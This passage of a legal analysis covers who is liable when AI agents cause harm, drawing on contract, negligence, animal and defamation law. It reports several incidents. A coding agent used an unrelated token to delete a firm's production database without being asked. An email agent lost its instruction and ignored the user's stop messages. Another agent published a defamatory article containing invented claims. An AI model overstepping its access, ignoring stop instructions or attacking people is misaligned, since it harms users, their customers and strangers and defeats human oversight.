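A shopper who accesses Amazon through an agent does not automatically violate the CFAA, which also requires the access to be intentional and unauthorised. Customers have Amazon's permission to log in to their own accounts, and a ban on certain software does not obviously take that permission away. In *Van Buren*, a police sergeant searched a licence-plate database in return for money, against his department's policy. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, since he was entitled to use the database. It warned that the opposite reading would criminalise a "breathtaking amount" of everyday computer use.

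The Ninth Circuit has reasoned similarly. In *Power Ventures* it said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), a support company had used automated tools, which Oracle's terms prohibited, to download files for clients who were entitled to them. The court held that this did not violate the Californian law either.

A user's legal position would be weaker if Amazon had sent them a personal letter withdrawing permission. *Van Buren* left open whether limits in contracts and policies can make access unauthorised, but *Power Ventures* held a company liable for continuing its access after a similar letter. Anyone who opens a new account to let a banned agent back in is taking a real legal risk.

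The CFAA's intent requirement protects users whose agents do things they did not intend. Suppose a user asks an agent to track a parcel, and the agent finds a flaw and uses it to read other customers' orders. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the user is the person who accessed those orders, but did not intend to. The law firm Shumaker notes that courts may have to decide whose intent counts when an agent acts. Wu argues that it has to be a human's, because present AI systems do not have intentions as humans do. If Wu is right, nobody in this example has violated the CFAA, but the user would violate it if the agent reported what it had found and the user told it to keep reading.

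English law is similar. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence only if they intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised.

Anti-hacking law is therefore of little use to people harmed by a careless user, and they would have to sue in negligence. The Ninth Circuit expressly declined to rule on tort claims, but its reasoning may still help these claimants. If the user counts as the person accessing a site, the user will struggle to argue that the agent's visit was someone else's act. The claimants would still have to prove duty, carelessness and damage.

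### Terms of service

The judges added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. According to HaystackID, Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt pointed out that platforms could now send users demand letters and sue them, much as the recording industry once did to its own customers. In September 2026 Amazon took the milder step of blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Shoppers saw a message that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to.

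A careful user can still be liable for breaking a contract, since liability for breach does not usually depend on carelessness. But to recover more than a token sum, Amazon would have to prove a loss, and one household's shopping is unlikely to cause much. Businesses risk larger damages. The data company hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment after a court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Most users are more likely to have their accounts closed than to pay damages. Amazon's terms allow it to close accounts, though Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that it had done so to anyone for using the Assistant. A small firm that makes most of its sales through one marketplace could lose far more from a closed account than it would pay in damages.

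An agent may also commit its user to terms the user has never seen. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a contract on a person's behalf even if no human reviewed what it did. The Ninth Circuit's description of the Assistant resembles the Act's earlier official comments, which describe such software as a tool and generally hold whoever uses it responsible for the results.

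The terms of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, explicitly make users responsible for what their agents do. Those terms bind only Moltbook and its users, so a stranger whom an agent defames there normally cannot sue to enforce them, and Moltbook cannot use them to escape any liability of its own to that stranger. But they could be useful as evidence, because a user who accepted them can hardly claim to have thought that the platform was responsible for the agent's posts.

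### AB 316 and the EU's AI Act

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The statute has no exception for private users, so it covers households as well as companies.

AB 316 still expressly lets defendants bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Suppose a Californian landlord's agent emails a tenant's bank details to a stranger. The landlord cannot argue in defence that the agent did it on its own, but can argue that a reasonable person would not have expected it, or that a fault in the provider's software was mostly to blame. Since people usually call an agent's conduct unforeseeable because it acts autonomously, much of the evidence for the barred defence will reach the court anyway. The tenant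 must still prove negligence, because AB 316 removes a defence without creating a new ground for suing.

The White House has been more concerned to protect developers. In March 2026, it recommended that Congress bar states from penalising them for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The recommendation does not itself change anyone's liability, but such a law could leave injured people with fewer defendants besides the user.

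The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "deployers", the people and organisations that use an AI system under their authority, but excludes personal, non-professional use. A parent whose agent books swimming lessons therefore has no duties as a deployer. A self-employed plumber whose agent answers customers is a deployer, but most deployers' duties concern high-risk uses such as recruitment and would not affect the plumber.

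Hobby projects that reach the public may be harder to classify. EU data protection law has a similar exception for households, and in *Ryneš* (2014) the Court of Justice held that the exception did not cover a home security camera that filmed the public street. A court might take the same view of an agent that publishes articles about strangers, though the AI Act words its exception differently.

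People the AI Act does not cover can still be liable for harm they cause. The Act regulates how companies and others build and use AI, and leaves compensation mainly to other laws. In Germany, for example, section 823 of the Civil Code requires anyone who negligently damages another person's property to pay for the damage, whether they were at work or at home. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

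### Treating an agent like an employee

Someone harmed by an AI agent would have an easier case if the law treated the agent as the user's employee, because an employer's vicarious liability does not depend on how carefully the employer chose and supervised the worker.

Consistency is a good argument for extending this rule. If a receptionist at a two-person letting agency carelessly sends a client's file to the wrong address, the firm is liable. If the firm replaces the receptionist with an AI agent that makes the same mistake, the client has to prove that one of the owners was careless, so the replacement reduces the firm's liability. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission argued that when autonomous technology does a human helper's job, its operator's liability should match an employer's. Users also resemble employers because they choose the agent, give it instructions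 and benefit from its work.

Employment law already limits this liability. In *Joel v. Morison* (1834), an English case that Wu cites, a servant driving a cart knocked down a pedestrian. The judge told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had made a detour while on his master's business, but not if the servant was "going on a frolic of his own". An agent that cancels a stranger's reservation to get its user into a gym class looks more like a servant making a detour on his master's business.

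The main objection is Li's, that software cannot commit a wrong for which an employer could be liable. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, supports it in a passage Wu quotes, which describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

A court could avoid this problem by asking whether the agent's conduct would have been wrongful if a human had done it. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI programs lack intentions, the law should hold those who employ them to objective standards of conduct. The Commission's experts suggested comparing an agent with a human helper until the technology outperforms people, and with other available technology after that. But this approach would make careful users pay for mistakes they could not have prevented. That might be fair for a firm that can insure itself and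 raise its prices, but it is harder to justify for a household. A judge may well prefer to leave such a change to the legislature.

The comparison with employment has another weakness. American and English courts do not usually hold people liable for the wrongs of independent contractors, and whether a worker counts as one depends largely on who controls how the work is done. A user who sets a goal and leaves the steps to the agent is in some ways like a customer hiring a plumber. But the user can decide which tools the agent may use, which few customers can do with a plumber.

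German law offers a compromise in section 831 of the Civil Code. A person who appoints someone else to do a task must pay for damage that the helper unlawfully causes while doing it, unless the person proves that they chose and supervised the helper with proper care, or that such care would not have prevented the damage. The helper need not have been at fault, so it matters less that software cannot be careless. The section was written for human helpers, and courts could apply it to AI agents only by analogy. If they did, users would have to prove that they had chosen the agent carefully, limited its access and monitored it. Users who had done all this could still lose if they had kept no record of it.

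## PocketOS: a small firm's agent deletes its database

Jer Crane is one of the few people who have published how they set up an agent that went wrong. He founded PocketOS, a small firm whose software lets rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, manage their reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the database that all those businesses relied on. Crane described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The people harmed were paying customers who lost money, so they would have a better claim than the stranger on the gym's waiting list in Melbourne.

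### Nine seconds

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, the same model as in the gym case. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It found a credential that did not match. Nobody had told it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway.

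To do that, the agent needed a credential that Railway would accept. It found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway a single request, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production data (the live records of PocketOS's customers) and the backups on the same volume. The newest copy Crane could recover was three months old.

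When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence, because a language model asked to explain an action will write something plausible, which may not be what led to the action. The record of the agent's tool calls would be more reliable.

The next morning, a Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Newer customers were missing from the database, although the payment system was still billing them.

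On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, as its employee Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A quicker answer from Railway might therefore have spared the rental companies the trouble they had on Saturday.

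Other customers cannot count on such a rescue. One customer's volume disappeared eleven days before PocketOS's. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told that customer that this kind of deletion was immediate and permanent. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad, who had accidentally erased a live database and had no backups, asked for the help PocketOS had received. Those who replied said Railway could do nothing because the safeguards that had saved PocketOS did not apply.

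### Where a precaution would have helped

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and had contacted a lawyer by the time he wrote his post. Both companies could have done more, but PocketOS could have too.

The easiest precaution was to keep the token away from the agent. PocketOS could have revoked it after setting up the domains, or stored it in a password manager instead of a file the agent could open. Either takes minutes, though finding every forgotten token on a developer's computer might take an afternoon. Crane says his firm would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. But misuse of even a token that could only change domains might have taken customers' websites offline, which was reason enough to store it safely.

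Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a token with less access. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full access. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but PocketOS's token had the widest access available. Abdelwahab admits that Railway "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". A token that worked only in the staging environment would have protected the live data at no extra cost.

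Security specialists call this least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. Crane still has a point, because Railway's narrower tokens mainly limit where a program can act, not what it can do there. If the domains belonged to PocketOS's live service, a token for managing them might also have allowed the agent to delete the live data. Only Railway could have offered a token limited to changing domains.

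Railway could also have put a confirmation step or a delay outside the agent's control. Customers who deleted a volume on its dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but programs that sent the same request directly did not. Railway extended the 48-hour window to programs within days of the incident, so the change was probably not very expensive. American courts do not accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, since that would discourage repairs, but a claimant can use the repair to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies that it was.

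Crane wants hosting companies to go further and require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a reply to a text message. This would be a nuisance for firms whose programs routinely delete storage, and delaying deletions gives much of the same protection. PocketOS might also have been able to make Cursor ask before running commands. Crane doesn't mention whether the firm had turned that step off. Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, users who let it run code automatically accept all the risks.

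The most valuable precaution was a recent backup with another company, which only PocketOS could arrange. Railway had disclosed that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but the warning is among the caveats at the end of its documentation page *Backups*, and Crane complained that it was buried. A nightly copy elsewhere, under a credential the agent could not reach, would not have prevented the deletion, but it would have reduced the gap in the records from three months to a day at most. It would also protect the firm's records against hackers, fires and careless employees.

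Hand's formula shows how little risk it takes to justify such a copy. Suppose that it costs PocketOS 500 dollars a year, including staff time, and that 100 rental companies would each lose 1,000 dollars if their records disappeared. The copy is worth making if the yearly probability of losing the main database is greater than

B / L = 500 / 100,000 = 0.005,

or one in 200. These figures are invented, but it is hard to think of realistic ones that would make the backup too expensive for a firm whose customers can't work without its records.

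### Why an instruction is not a technical limit

PocketOS and Summer Yue, the Meta director whose inbox OpenClaw deleted in February 2026, had both given their agents written safety rules. Yue told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. These instructions had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files.

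Her real inbox was much larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, OpenClaw compresses the older parts, a process called compaction. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a picture as a JPEG, which loses some of the detail. In Yue's case, compaction lost the instruction to wait. The agent deleted hundreds of emails and continued despite the messages she sent from her phone, so she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

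PocketOS's rules failed differently. After the deletion, its agent quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, which suggests that compaction had not removed it. The quoted rule mentioned commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, but not storage volumes. A written rule can therefore fail because the model loses it, disregards it or applies it too narrowly.

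An instruction only makes a model less likely to request a harmful action, while a technical limit stops the action even if the model requests it. If Yue had given her agent permission to read her emails but not to delete them, it could not have deleted them even after losing her instruction. Crane came to the same conclusion, calling such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". Yue's agent said afterwards that it would save her instruction as a permanent rule, which might protect it from compaction, but the model could still fail to follow it.

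In a negligence case, a written rule would show that the user had thought about the danger. That could count against a user who took no other precaution, much as Menlove's chimney showed that he knew his hay might burn. Yue, who called her error a "rookie mistake", had made a more serious effort by testing for weeks, but her test inbox was too small to reveal the problem.

### Pure economic loss

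At a technology conference in Barcelona soon afterwards, the researcher Kate Crawford used the phrase "accountability laundering" for companies that avoid responsibility by blaming an algorithm (Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). Crane's complaint about Cursor and Railway is similar, but his own customers could make the same complaint about a firm that answers them by publishing its agent's confession.

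If the companies sued in negligence, their main difficulty would be that their loss was purely economic. They lost working hours and perhaps some rentals, but nobody was injured and no car was damaged. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors cut a factory's power cable. The English Court of Appeal allowed the factory to recover the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal, but nothing for the further batches it could not melt while the power was off. A rental company's lost Saturday bookings resemble those further batches.

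The companies could argue that deleting their records was property damage. American courts have disagreed in insurance cases about whether losing data counts as such damage. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona treated the loss of a computer's programming as physical damage, but in 2003 a federal appeals court held that data was not tangible property. Even a sympathetic judge would have to consider that the records were on storage PocketOS rented and that Railway restored them.

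The rental companies had no contract with Railway or Cursor, and an old precedent is an obstacle to claims against either firm. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), in which a dry dock company carelessly damaged a steamboat's propeller. The people who had chartered the boat could not use it during the repairs, but the US Supreme Court refused them compensation because their only connection to the accident was a contract with the boat's owner. The rental companies likewise depended on a database that PocketOS was supposed to provide.

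California law is more generous. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the state's Supreme Court allowed an airport restaurant to sue a builder for finishing renovations to its premises late, even though the builder's contract was with the landlord. But that work was meant to benefit one particular restaurant, whereas Railway stores data for anyone who pays.

Courts limit these claims mainly because financial losses spread easily. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on a careless audit that accountants had prepared for somebody else. The New York judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". PocketOS has a list of its direct customers, so this worry is weaker for them than for the drivers who could not collect their cars, or for anyone who lost money because a driver arrived late.

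### Ramakrishnan's proposal

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks these limits will leave too many victims of AI agents without a remedy. One of his examples is an agent that defrauds a stranger to keep its user's online business profitable. Under present law, the developer of the model would owe the stranger no duty of care, even if it released the model without proper testing. The same is true when a chatbot causes severe emotional distress by engaging a child in sexual conversation.

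He proposes that developers should have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a human did them. He argues that developers have already promised governments to guard against such behaviour, and that they have a special responsibility for agents they have made. He also relies on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank over money its employee had obtained by fraud. The bank knew or should have known that the employee was a risk.

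Ramakrishnan takes the fear of unlimited liability seriously and rejects a general duty to prevent economic or emotional harm. Such a duty could make a developer liable for retiring a chatbot that users had become attached to, or a programming teacher liable for a pupil's online fraud. A duty tied to conduct that would be seriously wrong if a human did it is narrower.

That restriction would probably exclude PocketOS's customers. If the agent's explanation is right, it deleted live data that it had mistaken for test data. A human programmer who did that would be careless, but would not have committed fraud or deliberately destroyed the records. The proposal also concerns developers, so it would not extend PocketOS's own duties. The reasoning in *Moore* might apply to users, though, because someone who keeps running an agent after it has exceeded its instructions resembles an employer who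 ignores an employee's record.

### Contract claims

The rental companies' best claim against PocketOS is for breach of contract, because they would not have to establish a duty of care to strangers and contract law routinely compensates financial loss. In England, a business that contracts to provide services implicitly promises to use reasonable care and skill under the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982. American courts often find a similar promise in service contracts. PocketOS's customers would therefore still have to prove carelessness, unless it had guaranteed a result such as a certain amount of uptime.

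PocketOS's customers could recover only losses that both sides could have expected when they made the contract. This rule comes from *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), an English case in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late. The carrier did not have to pay for the mill's lost profits, because it had no reason to know that the mill would be idle without the shaft. PocketOS could hardly claim that it didn't know its customers depended on its service, since Crane wrote that some of them "literally cannot operate their businesses without us".

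The greater obstacle is the contract terms. The *Terms of Service* of BounceOS, another supplier of rental software, exclude liability for lost bookings and business interruption. If PocketOS's terms are similar, its customers may get very little. American courts usually enforce such clauses between businesses, although many make an exception for gross negligence. English courts are stricter under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which requires an exclusion in a firm's standard terms to be reasonable. A clause that left customers with nothing after their supplier lost their records might well fail that test.

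PocketOS would have trouble passing the cost on to its host, Railway. Under Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, which may not be the version PocketOS accepted, customers must make their own backups and cannot claim for lost data. The agreement limits Railway's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except in cases such as fraud or gross negligence. A customer must also cover Railway's losses if a third party sues Railway over the customer's negligence, so if a rental company sued Railway, PocketOS might have to pay.

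Moving to another host might not help much. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes account holders responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. A small firm that sells software can therefore owe its customers far more than it can recover from its suppliers. If PocketOS paid Railway $6,000 a year and its customers won $100,000, it could have to pay $94,000 itself.

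The drivers who turned up on Saturday had contracts with the rental companies, not with PocketOS. They would ask the rental company for a refund or another car, and the company could then try to recover the cost from PocketOS.

### The standard for a small firm

No court appears to have decided how careful a small firm must be with an AI agent. In principle, firms and private people must both take reasonable care, but what counts as reasonable depends on what they are doing and for whom. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a visitor to an English house fell when a door handle fitted by the householder came off in the visitor's hand. The Court of Appeal held the householder to the standard of a reasonably competent carpenter doing a small household job, not the standard a customer could demand from a professional under contract. The claim failed because he had met that standard of care.

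Businesses must show the skill their own trade requires. In *Philips v William Whiteley* (1938), a woman developed an infection after a jeweller pierced her ears. The English court expected the jeweller to be as careful as a competent jeweller, not as a surgeon. A florist whose agent answers emails would not need a security engineer's knowledge. PocketOS sells software and looks after other firms' records, so a court could expect it to know what its tokens allowed and where its backups were.

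It is reasonable to expect more care from a firm like this because its customers pay for its skill, cannot inspect its systems, and can all be affected by a single mistake. For the same reasons, it is reasonable to expect more care from a sole trader who stores clients' files than from a hobbyist whose agent can reach only the hobbyist's own files.

A firm's small size is a limited excuse because the firm chose to run the agent. In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1966), an appeal from Western Australia, the Privy Council took a landowner's resources into account because he had not created the danger, a fire that started when lightning struck a tree. A small firm could reasonably say that it cannot afford to have someone watch the agent all night, but lack of money would not excuse failing to revoke a token.

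Crane's best defence is that he had bought the leading model, written safety rules and followed the vendors' advice. Judge Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Following common practice helps defendants, but it does not prove that they took reasonable care.

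As in the gym case, a private person's expertise can count against them. James Wilson, technology editor of the security show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that he would not be comfortable running such agents without isolating them from his other systems and restricting their network traffic. A court might expect the same precautions of PocketOS, or of Yue if her inbox had contained other people's documents, but would be less likely to expect them of a retired teacher.

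EU law distinguishes between firms and households more explicitly. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a business that handles personal data must take security measures suited to the risk, including, where appropriate, the ability to restore the data promptly after an incident. Anyone who suffers damage because a business broke these rules can claim compensation, even if the damage is purely financial. A European driver whose booking disappeared could therefore have a claim against a firm like PocketOS, even without a contract between them. A person who lost a friend's address through an agent's error at home would not face such a claim, because of the household exception.

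## Dog owners: liability for an animal that acts on its own

An owner can train a dog, tie it up and choose where to take it, but cannot control what it does from one second to the next. English and American courts have spent about two centuries working out how much of the resulting harm the owner should pay for, and some lawyers now want to apply their answers to AI agents.

### What the owner knew

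At common law, the owner of a tame animal is strictly liable for the harm it does if he knew that it tended to attack people. A strong chain is no defence if the animal breaks it. In the leading case, *May v Burdett* (1846), a woman sued the keeper of a monkey that had bitten her. The English court held that she didn't have to allege carelessness, because his wrong was to keep a monkey that he knew attacked people. American courts follow much the same rule. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* applies it to owners who know or have reason to know that an animal has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category.

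An owner can learn that a dog is dangerous before it bites anyone, despite the common saying that every dog gets one free bite. In *Worth v Gilling* (1866), an English court thought it enough that a chained dog habitually rushed at passers-by and tried to bite them. Owners who know nothing bad about their dog can also be liable in negligence, for example if they let an excitable puppy loose beside a busy road. New York's highest court ruled out such claims in 2006 but allowed them in *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025), after a dog bit a postal worker delivering a parcel.

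Owners of wild animals are strictly liable whatever they know about the individual animal. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog barked at a trained elephant, and the elephant chased it and knocked over a booth, injuring the woman inside. The English judge accepted that this elephant might be no more dangerous than a cow, but he held the circus liable because elephants as a class are dangerous.

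England's Animals Act 1971 replaced these rules but kept the division between dangerous species and the rest. The keeper of a dog or horse is liable, even without being careless, if the harm was likely, or likely to be severe, because of characteristics the keeper knew about. Those characteristics must be unusual in the species, or usual only at particular times or in particular circumstances. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened several horses, which broke out of their field and collided with a car. Although the owners had fenced the field properly, the House of Lords held them liable by three votes to two, because horses are known to bolt when they panic. By the same reasoning, a user who knows that an agent turns hostile when people reject its work would have no defence in the fact that it is polite the rest of the time.

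If judges treated agents as wild animals, every user would be strictly liable from the first day, even one whose agent only reads a calendar. Treating agents as dogs would make users strictly liable only once they knew their agent had a dangerous tendency. Both rules mainly cover physical injury and property damage, so they would not have helped the removed gym member in Melbourne, and they would have helped PocketOS's customers only if deleted records counted as damaged property.

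### Dog-bite statutes and leash laws

More than half of American states have passed statutes that make owners pay for a dog's first bite. Under California's Civil Code, the owner is liable if the dog bites someone who is in a public place or lawfully on private property, whatever the dog's history. The rule covers only bites, so a cyclist whom the dog knocks over has to prove that the owner was negligent or knew the dog was dangerous. A similar statute for agents would need to specify a harm that, like a bite, is easy to recognise, such as deleting a stranger's records.

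German law holds hobby owners to a stricter standard than farmers. Under section 833 of the Civil Code, anyone who keeps an animal is strictly liable if it injures a person or damages property. But if it is a domestic animal that serves the keeper's work or livelihood, such as a farmer's cow, the keeper can escape liability by proving proper care. A similar rule for agents would make someone who runs one for amusement strictly liable, while a plumber whose agent answers customers could escape liability by proving proper care. This has some logic, because a hobbyist exposes strangers to a risk purely for his own enjoyment, but it is nearly the reverse of the usual argument that businesses should be more careful than households.

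Leash laws set out in advance what dog owners must do. In many American states, an owner who breaks one is automatically negligent if the dog then causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent, so no one has to prove what a reasonable owner would have done. No legislature appears to have passed an equivalent for AI agents run by private individuals, but some organisations have their own rules. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reports that Matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts, requires a human who understands the code to take part in any new contribution. Breaking a private rule like this isn't automatically negligent, but it suggests the user ignored a warning or never looked for one.

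### Does one incident put every user on notice?

If a dog bites a postman, its owner is on notice, but the owner of a similar dog next door is not. Two people who run the same AI model, however, have exact copies of it, so a tendency that appears in one agent may well be present in the other.

In *Tracey v. Solesky* (2012), Maryland's highest court held that owners who knew their dog was a pit bull were strictly liable for its attacks, even if that dog had never hurt anyone. Two years later, the state legislature replaced this rule with a presumption, for dogs of every breed, that the owner knew or should have known the dog was dangerous. The owner can rebut the presumption with evidence.

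English judges have considered an owner's knowledge of a breed when deciding negligence claims. In *Draper v Hodder* (1972), a pack of Jack Russell terriers attacked a small child. The strict rule did not apply because their owner did not know they were vicious. But he was an experienced breeder and should have realised that terriers running in a pack might attack, so the Court of Appeal held him liable for failing to keep them in.

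The same approach suits agents, because a report about someone else's agent can make a danger foreseeable without showing that it is likely. Suppose that a model has a one in 100,000 chance per year of attacking a stranger's reputation in any one user's hands. With a million users, there would be about ten attacks a year. Everyone could read about them, and yet nearly every user could run the agent for decades without seeing one. Even if each attack did 50,000 dollars of harm, the expected harm would be

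P × L = 0.00001 × 50,000 = 0.50 dollars

per user each year. A dog that has already bitten somebody is a far greater danger than that. It would be fair to expect every user to take cheap precautions after the first reports, but strict liability for all of them would be out of proportion.

As in the gym case, much depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior 2024) favours a broad description, since otherwise companies and users could always say they had not foreseen the specific failure. This is a good reason to hold providers, who can see reports from all their users, to a demanding standard. But "AI may misbehave" is too vague a warning for a private person to know which precaution to take.

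Comparing agents with one another is also difficult under the *Restatement*, which requires a dangerous tendency that is abnormal for the animal's category. If every copy of a model has the same dangerous tendency, that tendency is normal for the model. A court would have to compare the model with other models instead, or treat the whole model as a dangerous category, as the law treats elephants.

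Copies also differ in practice, because users give them different instructions, tools and memories. A provider can also replace the model overnight. The update may fix a fault the user knew about or introduce one nobody has seen, so months of good behaviour are less reassuring in an agent than in a dog.

### Weinstock's four animals

Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, has gone further than anyone else in applying dog law to agents. In a July 2026 interview with the Harvard Gazette, *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, he described a framework that sorts agents by how dangerous they are and by their domesticity, meaning how closely they are tied to a responsible person who can control them.

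| Animal | Danger | Tie to a responsible person | Weinstock's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Close | Air Canada's chatbot |
| Pit bull | High | Close | Military AI |
| Fox | Low | None | The agent that attacked a Matplotlib volunteer |
| Wolf | High | None | An agent that empties a crypto wallet |

Someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but a wolf's victim has no owner to sue. Weinstock wants to bring foxes and wolves under the rules for domestic animals, and mentions giving AI systems a form of legal personhood, similar to incorporation, so that people could sue them. He also compares agents that people "set and forget", which keep running after their task has ended, to stray dogs.

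An agent's danger depends heavily on the tools its user has given it. Weinstock says that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. A user can therefore turn the equivalent of a Pomeranian into a pit bull in a minute by adding a payment card, and reverse the change by removing it. Weinstock admires the Charter of the Forest, an English charter of 1217 that regulated the practice of cutting three claws from a dog's forefoot so that it could not chase the king's deer. Users can restrict an agent in a similar way through least privilege, which means giving it only the access its task requires.

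Wolves, or agents without owners, are less plausible, at least among personal agents, because someone usually pays for the computer and the model. Weinstock imagines thousands of layers of agents giving each other orders until nobody can trace cause and effect. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) also warns that corporate liability cannot reach agents without owners. Under the Animals Act's rule for strays, a person who stops owning or possessing an animal remains its keeper until someone else takes over. Users who lose interest in an agent should likewise remain responsible until they have shut it down and cancelled its credentials.

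### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Weinstock compared an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun to a fox. In February 2026 the agent submitted a change to Matplotlib's code, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because of the rule about human involvement. He had set the task aside for beginners to learn from, and the maintainers later decided that the change wasn't worth making.

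The agent then looked up Shambaugh's work and personal information and published an article of about 1,100 words on its blog, accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates this to 11 February. The article presented invented details as fact. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its article rather than his reply. The agent later published an apology.

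About six days after the attack, the agent's user came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. In the account Shambaugh published, the user says he told the agent to find and fix bugs, schedule its own tasks and blog often about its work. When it reported comments on its code, he usually replied along the lines of "you respond, dont ask me". He says he did not order the attack or read it before publication. After the agent told him about the negative reaction, he told it only to act more professionally.

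He also released the agent's SOUL.md, the file in which OpenClaw users describe an agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down, not to let humans or AI bully it, and not to be an asshole. OpenClaw's standard version of the file invites the agent to edit it, and the user said he did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared. The file contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards.

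Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that its user directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. The agent's activity record supports the first explanation. Shambaugh reports that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. But the record shows only that the software was running, and its user could have sent it a message at any time. According to Gizmodo, the evidence pointed to an agent directed to write hyperbolic posts, which would make a careless individual responsible.

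The user came forward, which undermines Weinstock's example. The agent he describes as uncontrollable and ownerless had an owner throughout, who could send it instructions and turn it off. It was like a dog whose owner had let it out without a collar.

Under the common-law rule for dogs, the user could have escaped strict liability for the only harm the agent did, because he may not have known beforehand that it was hostile. If he wrote the combative lines in SOUL.md himself, though, a court might compare that to training a guard dog. He certainly knew after the attack, but that knowledge would matter only for a later attack, and Shambaugh found none.

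### Defamation

Shambaugh's most natural claim is for defamation, which protects reputation and so avoids courts' reluctance to compensate non-physical harm in negligence cases. Three years earlier, researchers at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute (HIIG) in Berlin had asked whether a bot could insult a human, which seemed hypothetical at the time, according to HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026).

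American defamation law requires a false statement of fact, and much of the article was speculation about Shambaugh's motives. Courts generally treat a claim that someone acted out of insecurity as opinion. The invented details might qualify if they were damaging enough. In England, he would also have to show serious harm to his reputation under the Defamation Act 2013. He replied within a day and thinks his reply has worked so far, which would make serious harm harder to show.

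English and American defamation law treat fault differently. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), an English newspaper had to compensate a real Artemus Jones after printing a story about a character it believed it had invented. For a user who counts as the publisher, English defamation law therefore already resembles strict liability. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault. An American legislature that made users strictly liable for everything their agents do would probably have to exempt defamation, at least on matters of public concern.

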